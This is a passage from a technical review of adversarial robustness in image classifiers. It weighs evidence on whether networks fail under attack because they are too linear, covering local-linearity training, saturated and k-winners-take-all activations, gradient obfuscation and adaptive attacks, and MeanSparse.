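On CIFAR-10, PGD training reduced the typical density by about a third and DiffAI reduced it by about 70%. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear. Their MNIST results support this only for DiffAI, because the PGD-trained network typically had slightly more segments than the ordinary one. One reason may be that adversarially trained MNIST networks learn thresholding filters, and every threshold adds a bend to the function.

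### Whether the counts refute the linear explanation

Sotoudeh and Thakur's segment counts show that an image and its adversarial version do not lie on the same linear segment in the networks they tested. They say this falsifies the basic assumption of Goodfellow and colleagues, which they take to be that the two lie on the same segment. But the 2014 argument requires only an approximately linear response, and the number of segments is a poor measure of how much a function bends. A function whose slope alternates a thousand times between 1.00 and 1.01 has a thousand segments and stays within 1% of a straight line. The function |x| has only two segments, but its slope changes from -1 to 1 between them.

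The higher density of segments in the attack direction could also occur if the 2014 argument is right. An attacker's small changes add up, so they probably move the values inside the network much further than random changes of the same size do. More units would then cross zero and start new segments.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized that the argument does not need exact linearity, so they also compared the gradient at each image with the gradients in the later segments on the way to its adversarial version. The average difference was more than 250%. This is better evidence, and it agrees with the finding that PGD with many steps fools ordinary networks far more often than FGSM does, but it still does not measure the error in the output directly. The gradient has thousands of components, and the output along the line depends only on the gradient's projection onto the attack direction, so the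 rest of the gradient can change greatly without affecting the output.

The counts for adversarially trained networks show that fewer segments are associated with robustness. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer segments make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of segments, or some third factor causes both.

### The local linearity measure

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction. Writing ℓ(x) for the loss at image x, they defined

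$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\,\big|$$

The gradient at x predicts that a perturbation δ will change the loss by δ⊤∇ℓ(x). The measure γ is the largest error in that prediction within the perturbation limit, so a smaller γ means a more linear loss.

The actual change in the loss is the predicted change plus the error of the prediction. It follows that

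$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1 + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

The first inequality is Qin and colleagues' bound, and the second uses the attacker's best choice of signs. To raise the loss a lot, an attacker needs a large gradient or a large departure from linearity.

Suppose a network has a loss of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, its gradient components have an average size of 0.001, and γ is 0.1. At 8/255, the gradient term is 0.031 × 3,072 × 0.001, or about 0.10. No permitted perturbation can raise the loss above about 0.30, which corresponds to a probability of 74% for the correct class, so the network still classifies the photograph correctly. Making the response more linear would lower γ and strengthen the guarantee.

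The gradient and γ are also connected. Qin and colleagues show, using an approximation to the loss, that a small γ keeps the gradient term small too. A cruder version follows from the fact that this loss is never negative. Moving every pixel by ε against the gradient should lower the loss by ε‖∇ℓ‖₁, with an error of at most γ. Since the result cannot be below zero,

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1 \le \ell(x) + \gamma, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell(x+\delta) \le 2\,\ell(x) + 2\gamma$$

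A network can mislabel an image only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most 50%, which means a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69. An attack can therefore succeed only where ℓ(x) + γ is at least 0.35. If the loss were perfectly linear within the limit, attacks could succeed only on images whose correct class had a probability of at most 71% before the attack.

### Linear scores and a curved loss

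This does not necessarily contradict the 2014 argument that linear classifiers are easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a network's class scores respond linearly to the image, whereas γ measures the linearity of the loss, which is a curved function of the scores.

Measured by γ, a linear classifier that confidently labels an image correctly but fails under attack is very nonlinear. For example, suppose the classifier has two classes and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the correct class wins. At a margin of 5, the loss is 0.007 and almost flat. If an attacker can lower the margin by 10, the gradient predicts a loss of about 0.07, but the actual loss is 5.01. The difference, γ, is about 4.9, even though the classifier's scores are exactly linear.

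A small γ therefore means that the loss changes predictably within the limit. If the network is also confident and correct on the unmodified image, the loss must stay low within that limit, so an excessively linear loss cannot be why attacks succeed on such images. This does not show whether the scores are too linear, and attacks may still succeed on images that the network was unsure about before modification.

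Qin and colleagues measured γ while adversarially training a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. The table gives the order of magnitude of γ for training images at 8/255.

| PGD steps in training | γ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70 | 45.91 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20 | 46.03 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78 | 46.14 |

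When the attack used in training took only one or two steps, the network learned a jagged loss. That attack could no longer find harmful perturbations, but a longer one fooled the network on every test image. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. With four or more steps, the loss became nearly linear around the training images and the network gained real robustness.

So by this measure, successful adversarial training does produce a very linear loss, at least on the training images. If γ is 0.1, an attack can succeed only where the clean probability of the correct class is below about 78%. The network still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. The bound implies that for each of those images, either the clean probability was below about 78% or γ was above 0.1.

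### Training for linearity

Qin and colleagues turned the bound into a training method, the local linearity regularizer (LLR). It adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\,\big|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

Here δ_LLR is the perturbation, found with a few gradient steps, at which the straight-line prediction is worst, and λ and μ are weights. The method needs a smooth loss, so the networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

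Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already taken a related approach with CURE. They observed that adversarial training lowers the curvature of the loss and that the curvature is highest along the gradient. CURE imitates this effect by penalizing curvature, which takes much less computation than adversarial training. According to Qin and colleagues, the CURE paper reported robustness comparable to that of adversarial training.

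Qin and colleagues included a stronger attack in their comparison, which tries to make the network assign each image to every other class in turn, with 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points. All four networks in the table are WideResNet-28-8s with softplus activations, tested on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Figures are in percentages or percentage points.

| Training method | Clean | Robust, 20-step attack | Robust, strongest attack | Clean-robust gap |
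|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.11 | 56.76 | 48.79 | 36.3 |
| TRADES | 87.40 | 51.63 | 49.48 | 37.9 |
| CURE | 84.31 | 48.56 | 45.43 | 38.9 |
| LLR | 86.83 | 54.24 | 51.13 | 35.7 |

PGD training scores best under the 20-step attack, but its robust accuracy falls by eight points under the strongest attack, while the LLR network's falls by only three. When the loss is nearly linear, even a weak attack is unlikely to miss harmful perturbations, so training for linearity also makes the measurement of robust accuracy more reliable.

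CURE's score was also fairly stable, but lower than PGD training's under both attacks. The published CURE network did worse still, with robust accuracy of 39.76% under the 20-step attack and 37.57% under the strongest, and clean accuracy of 80.76%. Penalizing curvature therefore gave real robustness, but less than PGD training did.

LLR improved on PGD training in both clean and robust accuracy. If the linearity of the loss were causing the remaining errors, rewarding it should have lowered robust accuracy. But the gap between clean and robust accuracy narrowed by only 0.6 points. With a larger WideResNet-40-8, robust accuracy rose from 49.79% to 52.81% and the gap narrowed by about two points, to 33.5. The published TRADES network, a WideResNet-34-10 trained without an explicit penalty for nonlinearity, came close, with 52.58% under the same attack.

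Two further comparisons isolate the effect of linearity. When Qin and colleagues removed the gradient penalty and kept only the penalty on γ, robust accuracy was 49.38%, slightly above that of PGD training. Networks trained with only the γ penalty and two gradient steps per image reached 90.46% clean and 44.50% robust accuracy, while adversarial training with two steps reached 76.63% clean and 0% robust accuracy.

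On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps, and it trained five times as fast. At 16/255, robust accuracy was about 6% with either method, and clean accuracy was lower with LLR (51.2%) than with adversarial training (64.1%). Attacks on the LLR network at 16/255 added faint parts of other objects to the images, so this limit may allow changes that alter what a picture shows.

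### A network with a linear last step

The only one of these linearity methods with SVHN results makes a different quantity linear. Sarkar, Gupta and Iyengar (2019), in *Enforcing Linearity in DNN succours Robustness and Adversarial Image Generation*, built a network with two branches. One branch turns an image into a list of ten numbers, the concept vector C, and the other turns the same image into a 10 × 10 matrix of weights, G. Multiplying C by G gives the class scores l. A penalty is meant to make the scores behave as a linear function of C with weights G:

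$$\Big\|\frac{\partial\, l}{\partial C} - G\Big\|_2$$

They trained the network adversarially and added a penalty for changes in C and G under attack. All robust accuracies below are against ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 robust (%) | SVHN clean (%) | SVHN robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained wide ResNet | 87.27 | 47.12 | 91.88 | 54.58 |
| Two-branch network, all penalties | 87.65 | 54.77 | 95.11 | 61.37 |

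The paper's text gives the last figure as 60.41%. With either figure, the clean-robust gap on SVHN is smaller than the wide ResNet's. Sarkar and colleagues credit the linearity penalty with most of the gain within the two-branch design. Without the two added penalties, robust accuracy was 47.02% on CIFAR-10 and 54.17% on SVHN. Adding only the linearity penalty raised these to 54.39% and 60.61%, while adding only the penalty on changes in C and G raised them to 49.75% and 55.70%.

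The penalty as written seems unable to have this effect. Separate branches compute C and G, and the scores are their product, so the derivative of the scores with respect to C is exactly G and the penalty would always be zero. Either the training code used a different formula or the gain came from something else.

The attack was also weak. In tests by Qin and colleagues, a PGD-trained network's accuracy was eight points lower under the strongest attack than under a 20-step attack, a bigger difference than the improvement that Sarkar and colleagues report. Even if that improvement is real, it is weak evidence about linearity within the perturbation limit, because both C and G are highly nonlinear functions of the pixels.

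### Gradient size and the number of inputs

The gradient's size matters as much as how constant it stays. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) traced large gradients to how practitioners choose a network's random starting weights.

To keep the output of a unit with d inputs at a stable size, practitioners give each starting weight a variance of about 1/d, so a typical weight has a size of 1/√d. The absolute weights then add up to about √d, and an attacker who can change each input by up to ε can change the output by about ε√d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they held the typical weight fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d rule holds at the start of training for a wide range of ReLU networks, almost regardless of their architecture. Their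 theorems do not cover residual networks, which most of the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers use.

To test whether the rule still holds after training, CIFAR-10 images were enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. The largest images have 64 times as many inputs, so the rule predicts that the sum of the absolute gradient components will be eight times as large. After ordinary training, this sum did grow with √d, where d is the number of inputs, and the networks became more vulnerable. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size.

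Tanay and Griffin had found almost no such effect when they enlarged digits for a linear classifier. The two results are compatible because a classifier can divide a pixel's original weight among its copies, and the attacker then gains nothing from the larger image. Ordinary training did not produce this solution in convolutional networks. Strong enough PGD training removed most of the dependence on image size, as if the network had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels. Large inputs therefore make a network vulnerable only if training leaves its gradients too large.

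In another experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step attacks or PGD. With every method, vulnerability followed the average size of the gradient almost exactly, and the trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability were similar. This is good evidence that the gradient term dominates under very weak attacks. The attacks were limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255, and to only 0.2/255 in the experiments with enlarged images. Linear approximations are most accurate over short distances, so these results do not establish that the gradient term also dominates at 8/255.

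As training continued, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the difference was larger for larger inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, networks may return to the behaviour they had before training. They link this to the poor robust generalization that Schmidt and colleagues attributed to too little data, but propose redesigning networks as an alternative to collecting more images. The gradient evidence helps explain what fails to generalize, but it does not show whether more data or a different architecture would fix it.

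An experiment meant to test linearity can end up testing the size of the gradient instead. Li, Fan and colleagues tried to make classifiers less linear with weight decay, a penalty on large weights (*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*). The effect on accuracy under attack was inconclusive, although stronger weight decay clearly went with lower confidence. Shrinking the weights of a linear function makes its gradient smaller but leaves it just as linear, so the experiment tested the size of the weights.

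### Linear in the weights

A network can also be nearly linear in its weights. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, studied this kind of linearity with the tangent kernel, which compares two images x and x′ by how the network's output f for each depends on the weights θ:

$$k(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

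If k is large, a change of weights that raises the output for one image also raises it for the other. Earlier work had found that the kernel changes rapidly at the start of ordinary training and then settles. After that, the network behaves roughly like a linear model whose inputs are the gradients ∇θf(x). These gradients can still be very nonlinear in the pixels, just as a + bx + cx² is linear in a, b and c but nonlinear in x.

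Loo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under both ordinary and adversarial training, the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 passes through the data, but the two final kernels differed. The adversarial kernel spread its weight over more directions, and its features were shared more between classes. Images generated to match its main directions clearly resembled different classes, while those generated from the ordinary kernel showed mostly uninterpretable edges. Loo and colleagues take this as support for Allen-Zhu and Li's theory that adversarial training purifies features.

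They then froze the kernel, discarded the original network's output and trained a new linear model on the frozen features. The CIFAR-10 results below are for PGD attacks at 4/255.

| Source of the frozen features | Training of the linear model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard adversarial training) | – | 81.58 | 51.77 |
| Adversarial training | Clean images | 79.65 | 55.46 |
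| Adversarial training | Attacked images | 81.23 | 57.50 |
| Ordinary training | Clean images | 85.06 | 41.41 |
| Ordinary training | Attacked images | 84.85 | 76.15 |

The second row suggests that the features themselves are robust, because the linear model was trained without attacked images. If the result in the last row held up, the clean-robust gap would be under nine points without any additional photographs, compared with about 30 for standard adversarial training.

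There are good reasons to doubt this. Even a linear model trained only on clean images reached 41.41% robust accuracy using features from an ordinary network that had no robust accuracy of its own. Attacks on the frozen-feature models also transferred poorly to ordinary networks. Loo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two kinds of model use different features, but it could also mean that the attack failed to find harmful perturbations. They acknowledge that PGD is unproven against this kind of model, and they did not report a certified accuracy.

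The experiment concerns linearity in the weights. A model can be exactly linear in its weights and have any amount of curvature in the pixels, so the experiment does not test whether networks respond too linearly to images. If a stronger attack confirmed the result, it would still be strong evidence that the way networks learn, and not only the number of photographs, limits robust accuracy.

### Which meaning of "too linear" the measurements test

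The segment counts, γ and the gradient measurements all concern linearity within the perturbation limit. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are quite linear in this sense, but the evidence suggests that this protects them. Adversarial training with enough PGD steps lowers γ a hundredfold compared with training that fails, and LLR improves robustness by penalizing a high γ. These results are strong evidence against an excessively linear loss as the cause of the remaining errors, but weaker evidence against excessively linear class scores, which γ does not measure.

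These experiments do not test whether adversarially trained networks remain linear far from the images, or whether deep networks belong to too simple a family. LLR and CURE change only how familiar architectures are trained, and nearly all of the gap remains. Another kind of network might keep its loss low and predictable around new images as well as the ones it trained on, but testing that requires changing the architecture.

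## Making networks less linear

If networks resist attacks poorly because they are too linear, making them less linear should narrow the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Starting in 2017, several researchers changed the activation function, the step that makes a network nonlinear, and reported large gains without extra images. When others re-tested two of these defences with better attacks, the gains almost disappeared. Smaller changes to adversarially trained networks have held up better, but they narrow the gap by a few points at most.

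### Saturated units

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up in a linear sum. They pointed out that the branches of a neuron in the brain act more like switches, and only about 10 to 100 inputs can add up linearly. To imitate this, they trained networks whose units were mostly saturated, meaning they were on a flat part of their activation function, where a small change in input has no effect.

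A sigmoid unit, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, is flat at both ends. A ReLU is flat wherever its input is negative. Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty to the training loss for the input h of every unit in every layer:

$$\lambda \sum_{\text{units}} \phi_c(h), \qquad \phi_c(h) = \begin{cases}\sigma(h)\,(1-\sigma(h)) & \text{for a sigmoid } \sigma\\ \max(0, h) & \text{for a ReLU}\end{cases}$$

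The penalty is close to zero for a saturated unit. Its weight λ started at zero and rose gradually, which proved essential for training. Training used no adversarial examples. The table gives the networks' percentage accuracy on MNIST, with FGSM at the limit of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used.

| Network | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | Saturated, clean | Saturated, attacked |
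|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer, sigmoid | 0 | 81.71 | 97.01 | 94.43 |
| Three-layer, ReLU | 0.41 | 91.04 | 95.24 | 94.59 |
| Convolutional, ReLU | 5.62 | 83.83 | 99.33 | 98.45 |

For the convolutional network, the clean-robust gap was less than one point. A month later, in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own saturated versions of the two three-layer networks. These also looked robust, with 96.6% accuracy under FGSM for the sigmoid network and 98.0% for the ReLU network.

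Brendel and Bethge then found that more than 98% of the gradient components in the sigmoid network were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every component was zero. FGSM moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so the attack left those images unchanged.

The zeros came from rounding. When the input to a sigmoid is 20, the output is about two billionths below 1. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to exactly 1, so the computed slope σ(1 − σ) is exactly 0. If the input is halved to 10, the output hardly changes, at 0.99995, but the slope is about 0.00005, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow.

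Brendel and Bethge used the same trick, making the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient and then applying the perturbation to the unmodified saturated network. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. For the ReLU network, they scaled down the values in the last layer, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. They did not have the original code, so they tested their own copies, which had the same apparent robustness, and could not be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way. They did not re-test the convolutional network.

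The saturated networks also had a few large weights and many small ones, and Nayebi and Ganguli reported that such a distribution can protect even a linear classifier. The vulnerability of a linear score depends on the sum of its absolute weights. If 3,072 equal weights have a Euclidean length of 1, that sum is about 55. If only 30 weights are nonzero, and they are equal and have the same combined length, the sum is about 5.5, a tenth as much. This protection comes from relying on fewer inputs, so it would not support the linearity explanation even if it worked on photographs.

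### How a vulnerable network can look robust

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of misleading gradients. Rounding an undefended network's class scores to extremely fine steps hardly changes its answers, so it is as vulnerable as before. But each score is now flat everywhere except at the jumps between steps, so an attack that follows the gradient cannot move.

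An attacker can easily estimate the slope without gradients by comparing scores at points farther apart. Suppose a score rises in steps 0.001 high, at an average of 3 per unit of input. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, but moving the input by 0.01 still raises the score by about 0.03.

Another method, the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), uses the real layer to compute the network's output but replaces it with a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. If these attacks succeed where PGD fails, the defence has only hidden the harmful perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each, and found that every defence's accuracy under attack was substantially lower than claimed.

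### Keeping only the largest activations

One of the thirteen, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, deliberately made gradients useless to attackers. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. They said they wanted to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than eliminate them.

Suppose a layer produces the values 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00, and k is 2. The function keeps the first two values and sets the others to 0. If a perturbation raises the third value by just 0.02, to 3.02, the second output drops from 3.01 to 0 and the third jumps from 0 to 3.02.

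Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even small perturbations are very likely to change which units keep their values. Jumps are much rarer when the weights change and the image stays the same, so ordinary training methods still work. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 networks that kept 10% of the values in each layer. The perturbation limit was about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 12/255 for SVHN.

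| Dataset | Activation, with adversarial training | Clean (%) | Claimed robust (%) | Claimed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 83.5 | 43.6 | 39.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | k-winners-take-all | 78.9 | 50.7 | 28.2 |
| SVHN | ReLU | 84.2 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| SVHN | k-winners-take-all | 79.9 | 56.9 | 23.0 |

With ordinary training, robust accuracy appeared to rise from zero to 13.1% on CIFAR-10 and 10.2% on SVHN.

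Tramèr and colleagues first attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with 400 steps of PGD. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they moved an image gradually in a random direction, the loss stayed flat, jumped to a new value and stayed flat again, all within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient on one flat stretch gave no information about the next.

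They therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and left the overall slope. After 100 steps of this attack, robust accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. They give the original claim for the adversarially trained network as 50.0%.

An adversarially trained ReLU network of the same design keeps more than 40%, so the new activation function removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. The PGD attack used in training probably failed to find harmful perturbations, so the network had nothing to learn from. Qin and colleagues saw the same failure in networks trained against one or two PGD steps. Nobody in these papers appears to have repeated the attack on the SVHN networks, but those networks rely on the same jumps, so the claimed 56.9% deserves little trust.

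A k-winners-take-all network is extremely nonlinear within the perturbation limit, yet it is completely vulnerable, which is evidence against the simplest form of the linearity explanation. Rounding protects the classifier in Nakkiran's artificial task because it removes small changes, whereas k-winners-take-all can magnify them. Robustness therefore depends more on whether a nonlinearity removes or magnifies small changes than on how nonlinear it is.

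Two related proposals were not among the thirteen defences. Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield used memory models with steep energy functions, in which a unit's influence grows as a high power of its match with the input, so one close match outweighs many weak ones. Andras Rozsa and Terrance Boult proposed a "tent" activation, which rises to a peak and falls back to zero, so very large inputs produce an output of zero. Both ideas are closer to the RBF units that Goodfellow and colleagues had struggled to train in deep networks.

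### Smooth activation functions

Other researchers kept adversarial training but made the activation function smoother, and Amini and colleagues summarize two such studies from 2020. Cihang Xie and colleagues argued that the sharp corner of the ReLU makes it harder to find adversarial examples during training. They replaced the ReLU with a smooth approximation and reported better robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy. Sven Gowal and colleagues compared several activation functions under adversarial training and also found that smooth ones did better.

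Smooth activation functions are meant to make optimization easier rather than to make the network more nonlinear. Far from zero, smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU behave almost exactly like a ReLU. At the corner of a ReLU, the slope changes abruptly, so the gradient on one side doesn't indicate the slope on the other. The slope of a smooth function changes gradually, which helps the attacker in the training loop find stronger perturbations. A later study by Vasu Singla and colleagues found that activation functions with lower curvature give more robustness. The linearity explanation would predict the opposite, but the finding agrees with the gains from training for local linearity.

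Amini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of six activation functions, using ten-step PGD at 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with the two PGD-based attacks in AutoAttack. PSiLU and PSSiLU are versions of SiLU whose shape is learned during training.

| Activation | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.59 | 47.77 | 35.8 |
| ELU | 81.65 | 46.65 | 35.0 |
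| GELU | 84.59 | 49.12 | 35.5 |
| SiLU | 83.05 | 48.54 | 34.5 |
| PSiLU | 84.80 | 48.02 | 36.8 |
| PSSiLU | 83.95 | 48.03 | 35.9 |

GELU, the best smooth function, raised robust accuracy by 1.35 points and clean accuracy by one point compared with ReLU, so the gap hardly changed. The adjustable functions did no better than the fixed ones. Amini and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

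### Larger networks

Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification needs a larger network because the decision boundary has to be more complicated. A straight line may separate two sets of points, but an ℓ∞ attack can move each point anywhere within a small square, and a boundary that separates the two sets of squares may have to bend many times.

They tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a tiny network that began with two convolutional filters in its first layer and four in its second. On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard ResNet with one ten times as wide. On both datasets, the training loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew. With ordinary training, extra size improved resistance only to one-step attacks, and mainly when the perturbations were small.

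Widening a ReLU network adds capacity by giving it more linear pieces to form a complicated boundary, but each unit still responds to its input the same way. Width may also make training easier, and these experiments do not separate that effect from the effect of added capacity.

The strength of the attack used in training also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against FGSM at the larger perturbation limits, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations it produces. Whatever their size, they classified unmodified images poorly and had no resistance to PGD. Limited size also explains only part of the gap between clean and robust accuracy, which still exceeded 40 points in the wide CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD.

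### Suppressing small deviations inside the network

*MeanSparse*, which achieved the highest score in the CIFAR-10 ranking that Bunzel examined, adds a nonlinearity to a network after adversarial training. Amini and colleagues suspected that adversarially trained networks still respond weakly to features an attacker can manipulate, and that these responses appear as small deviations from each feature's usual value.

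Their method first freezes the network's weights. It then runs all the training images through the network once and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, which is the set of values that one filter produces across an image. Before every activation function, it inserts a step that changes each value a as follows:

$$a \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

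The number α is the same throughout the network. Amini and colleagues try several values and keep one that raises robust accuracy without noticeably lowering clean accuracy, usually around 0.2. If a channel's values followed a normal distribution, an α of 0.2 would replace about 16% of them with the mean. Values near the mean are the most common, so they should carry little information about the image, but an attacker can still change them.

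This step thresholds learned features, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis, whereas the filters that made no significant difference on CIFAR-10 acted on pixels. It can also magnify perturbations, because its output jumps at each edge of the range it sets to zero. With α at 0.2, a perturbation that moves a value from 0.19 to 0.21 standard deviations above the mean changes the output by 0.21 standard deviations instead of 0.02. The method helps only if the perturbations it removes matter more than those it magnifies.

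Amini and colleagues applied it to the most robust published networks they could find and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and limit | Clean before | Clean after | Robust before | Robust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68 | 93.63 | 73.71 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54 | 95.49 | 84.97 | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22 | 75.17 | 42.67 | 44.78 |
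| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.92 | 78.86 | 59.56 | 62.12 |

The clean-robust gap narrowed by 1.6 to 2.6 points, almost entirely because robust accuracy rose. A larger α increases robustness up to a point but reduces clean accuracy. On the GELU ResNet-18, an α of 0.35 raised robust accuracy from 49.12% to 51.36% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.59% to 83.51%.

The threshold cannot replace adversarial training. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, it raised accuracy at a limit of 1/255 from 49.09% to as much as 56.36%, but at 8/255 the network still failed on almost every image.

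### Whether the gain is real

The new step's output is constant inside the band around the mean, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks the gradient and could explain part of the gain. They ran two checks on the GELU ResNet-18.

The first was Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. Accuracy under this attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30% with an α of 0.2. If the method had only hidden the gradient, an attack that never uses it should have succeeded as often as before. But Square Attack is much weaker than the gradient attacks on this network, so it may miss perturbations that a stronger attack would find.

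The second attack was a version of PGD that uses the locations of the new steps. It penalizes changes to any value that the network would replace with the mean, which steers the perturbation towards values that pass through. The table compares it with ordinary PGD, both run for 50 iterations.

| α | Robust, ordinary PGD (%) | Robust, worst adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 51.56 | 51.56 |
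| 0.20 | 53.89 | 53.56 |
| 0.35 | 55.50 | 55.26 |

The adapted attack removed at most about a third of a point, leaving gains of 2.0 and 3.7 points. These checks make it likely that some of the improvement is real, but they cover only one small network, not the one with 75.28%. The reported experiments also omit two natural attacks. One is BPDA with the new step left out of the gradient calculation, which should work well because the step leaves most values unchanged. The other is the gradient averaging that defeated k-winners-take-all.

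### Other changes to the architecture

Redesigning the rest of the network has had small effects too. RaWideResNet-70-16, a 2023 design built for robustness, scores 71.07% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.69% for the plain WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues. Adding the MeanSparse step to the plain network raises its score to 71.41%. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has a clean accuracy of about 95.2%, the highest of the 98 networks in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison, so it mainly reduces the loss of clean accuracy.

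Kai Wang, whose 2026 preprint claims 76.4% robust accuracy, blames the last layer. An ordinary last layer scores a class by multiplying the image's features z by a weight vector w. Wang instead uses the distance from z to a class centre c, and argues that attacks change distances proportionally less. In an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the angle between z and the correct class's w is about 67 degrees, so moving z along w by 10% of z's length changes the score by about 25%. In a network trained with distances, the angle between z and c is about 74 degrees, and if c and z are equally long, moving z by 10% of its length changes the distance by at most about 8%.

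But a classifier chooses between classes by comparing their scores, and distances to fixed centres do not make that comparison less linear:

$$\|z-c\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z\cdot c + \|c\|^2$$

‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest z·c − ½‖c‖², which is a linear function of the features. Wang's full method is nonlinear, though, because it moves the centres according to the old layer's predictions for the current batch of images. Moving the centres also makes the gradients unreliable, so Wang's custom attack targets substitute networks, including the original network.

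### Attacked training images

Amini and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 training images, which distinguishes failures to fit the training data from failures to generalize to new images. They used one of AutoAttack's PGD attacks, which gives slightly higher robust accuracies than the full set of attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean, training | Robust, training | Clean, test | Robust, test |
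|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 99.37 | 94.69 | 93.26 | 73.45 |
| With MeanSparse, α = 0.20 | 99.33 | 94.93 | 93.18 | 74.11 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 99.15 | 93.44 | 93.27 | 73.87 |
| With MeanSparse, α = 0.25 | 99.10 | 93.71 | 93.24 | 74.74 |

The gap between clean and robust accuracy in the unmodified networks is only about 5 or 6 points on training photographs. On test photographs it is between 19 and 20 points, close to their robust generalization gaps of about 20 and 21. If their architecture made these networks too linear to resist attacks at 8/255, they should fail on training photographs as well. Any excess linearity that reduces robustness must therefore arise mostly on new images.

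MeanSparse improved robust accuracy by about 0.25 points on training photographs and by 0.7 to 0.9 points on test photographs, so most of its benefit also comes from better generalization. It may work by removing weak responses that the network learned from too few examples, much as thresholding removed the need for extra training images in the Bernoulli model.

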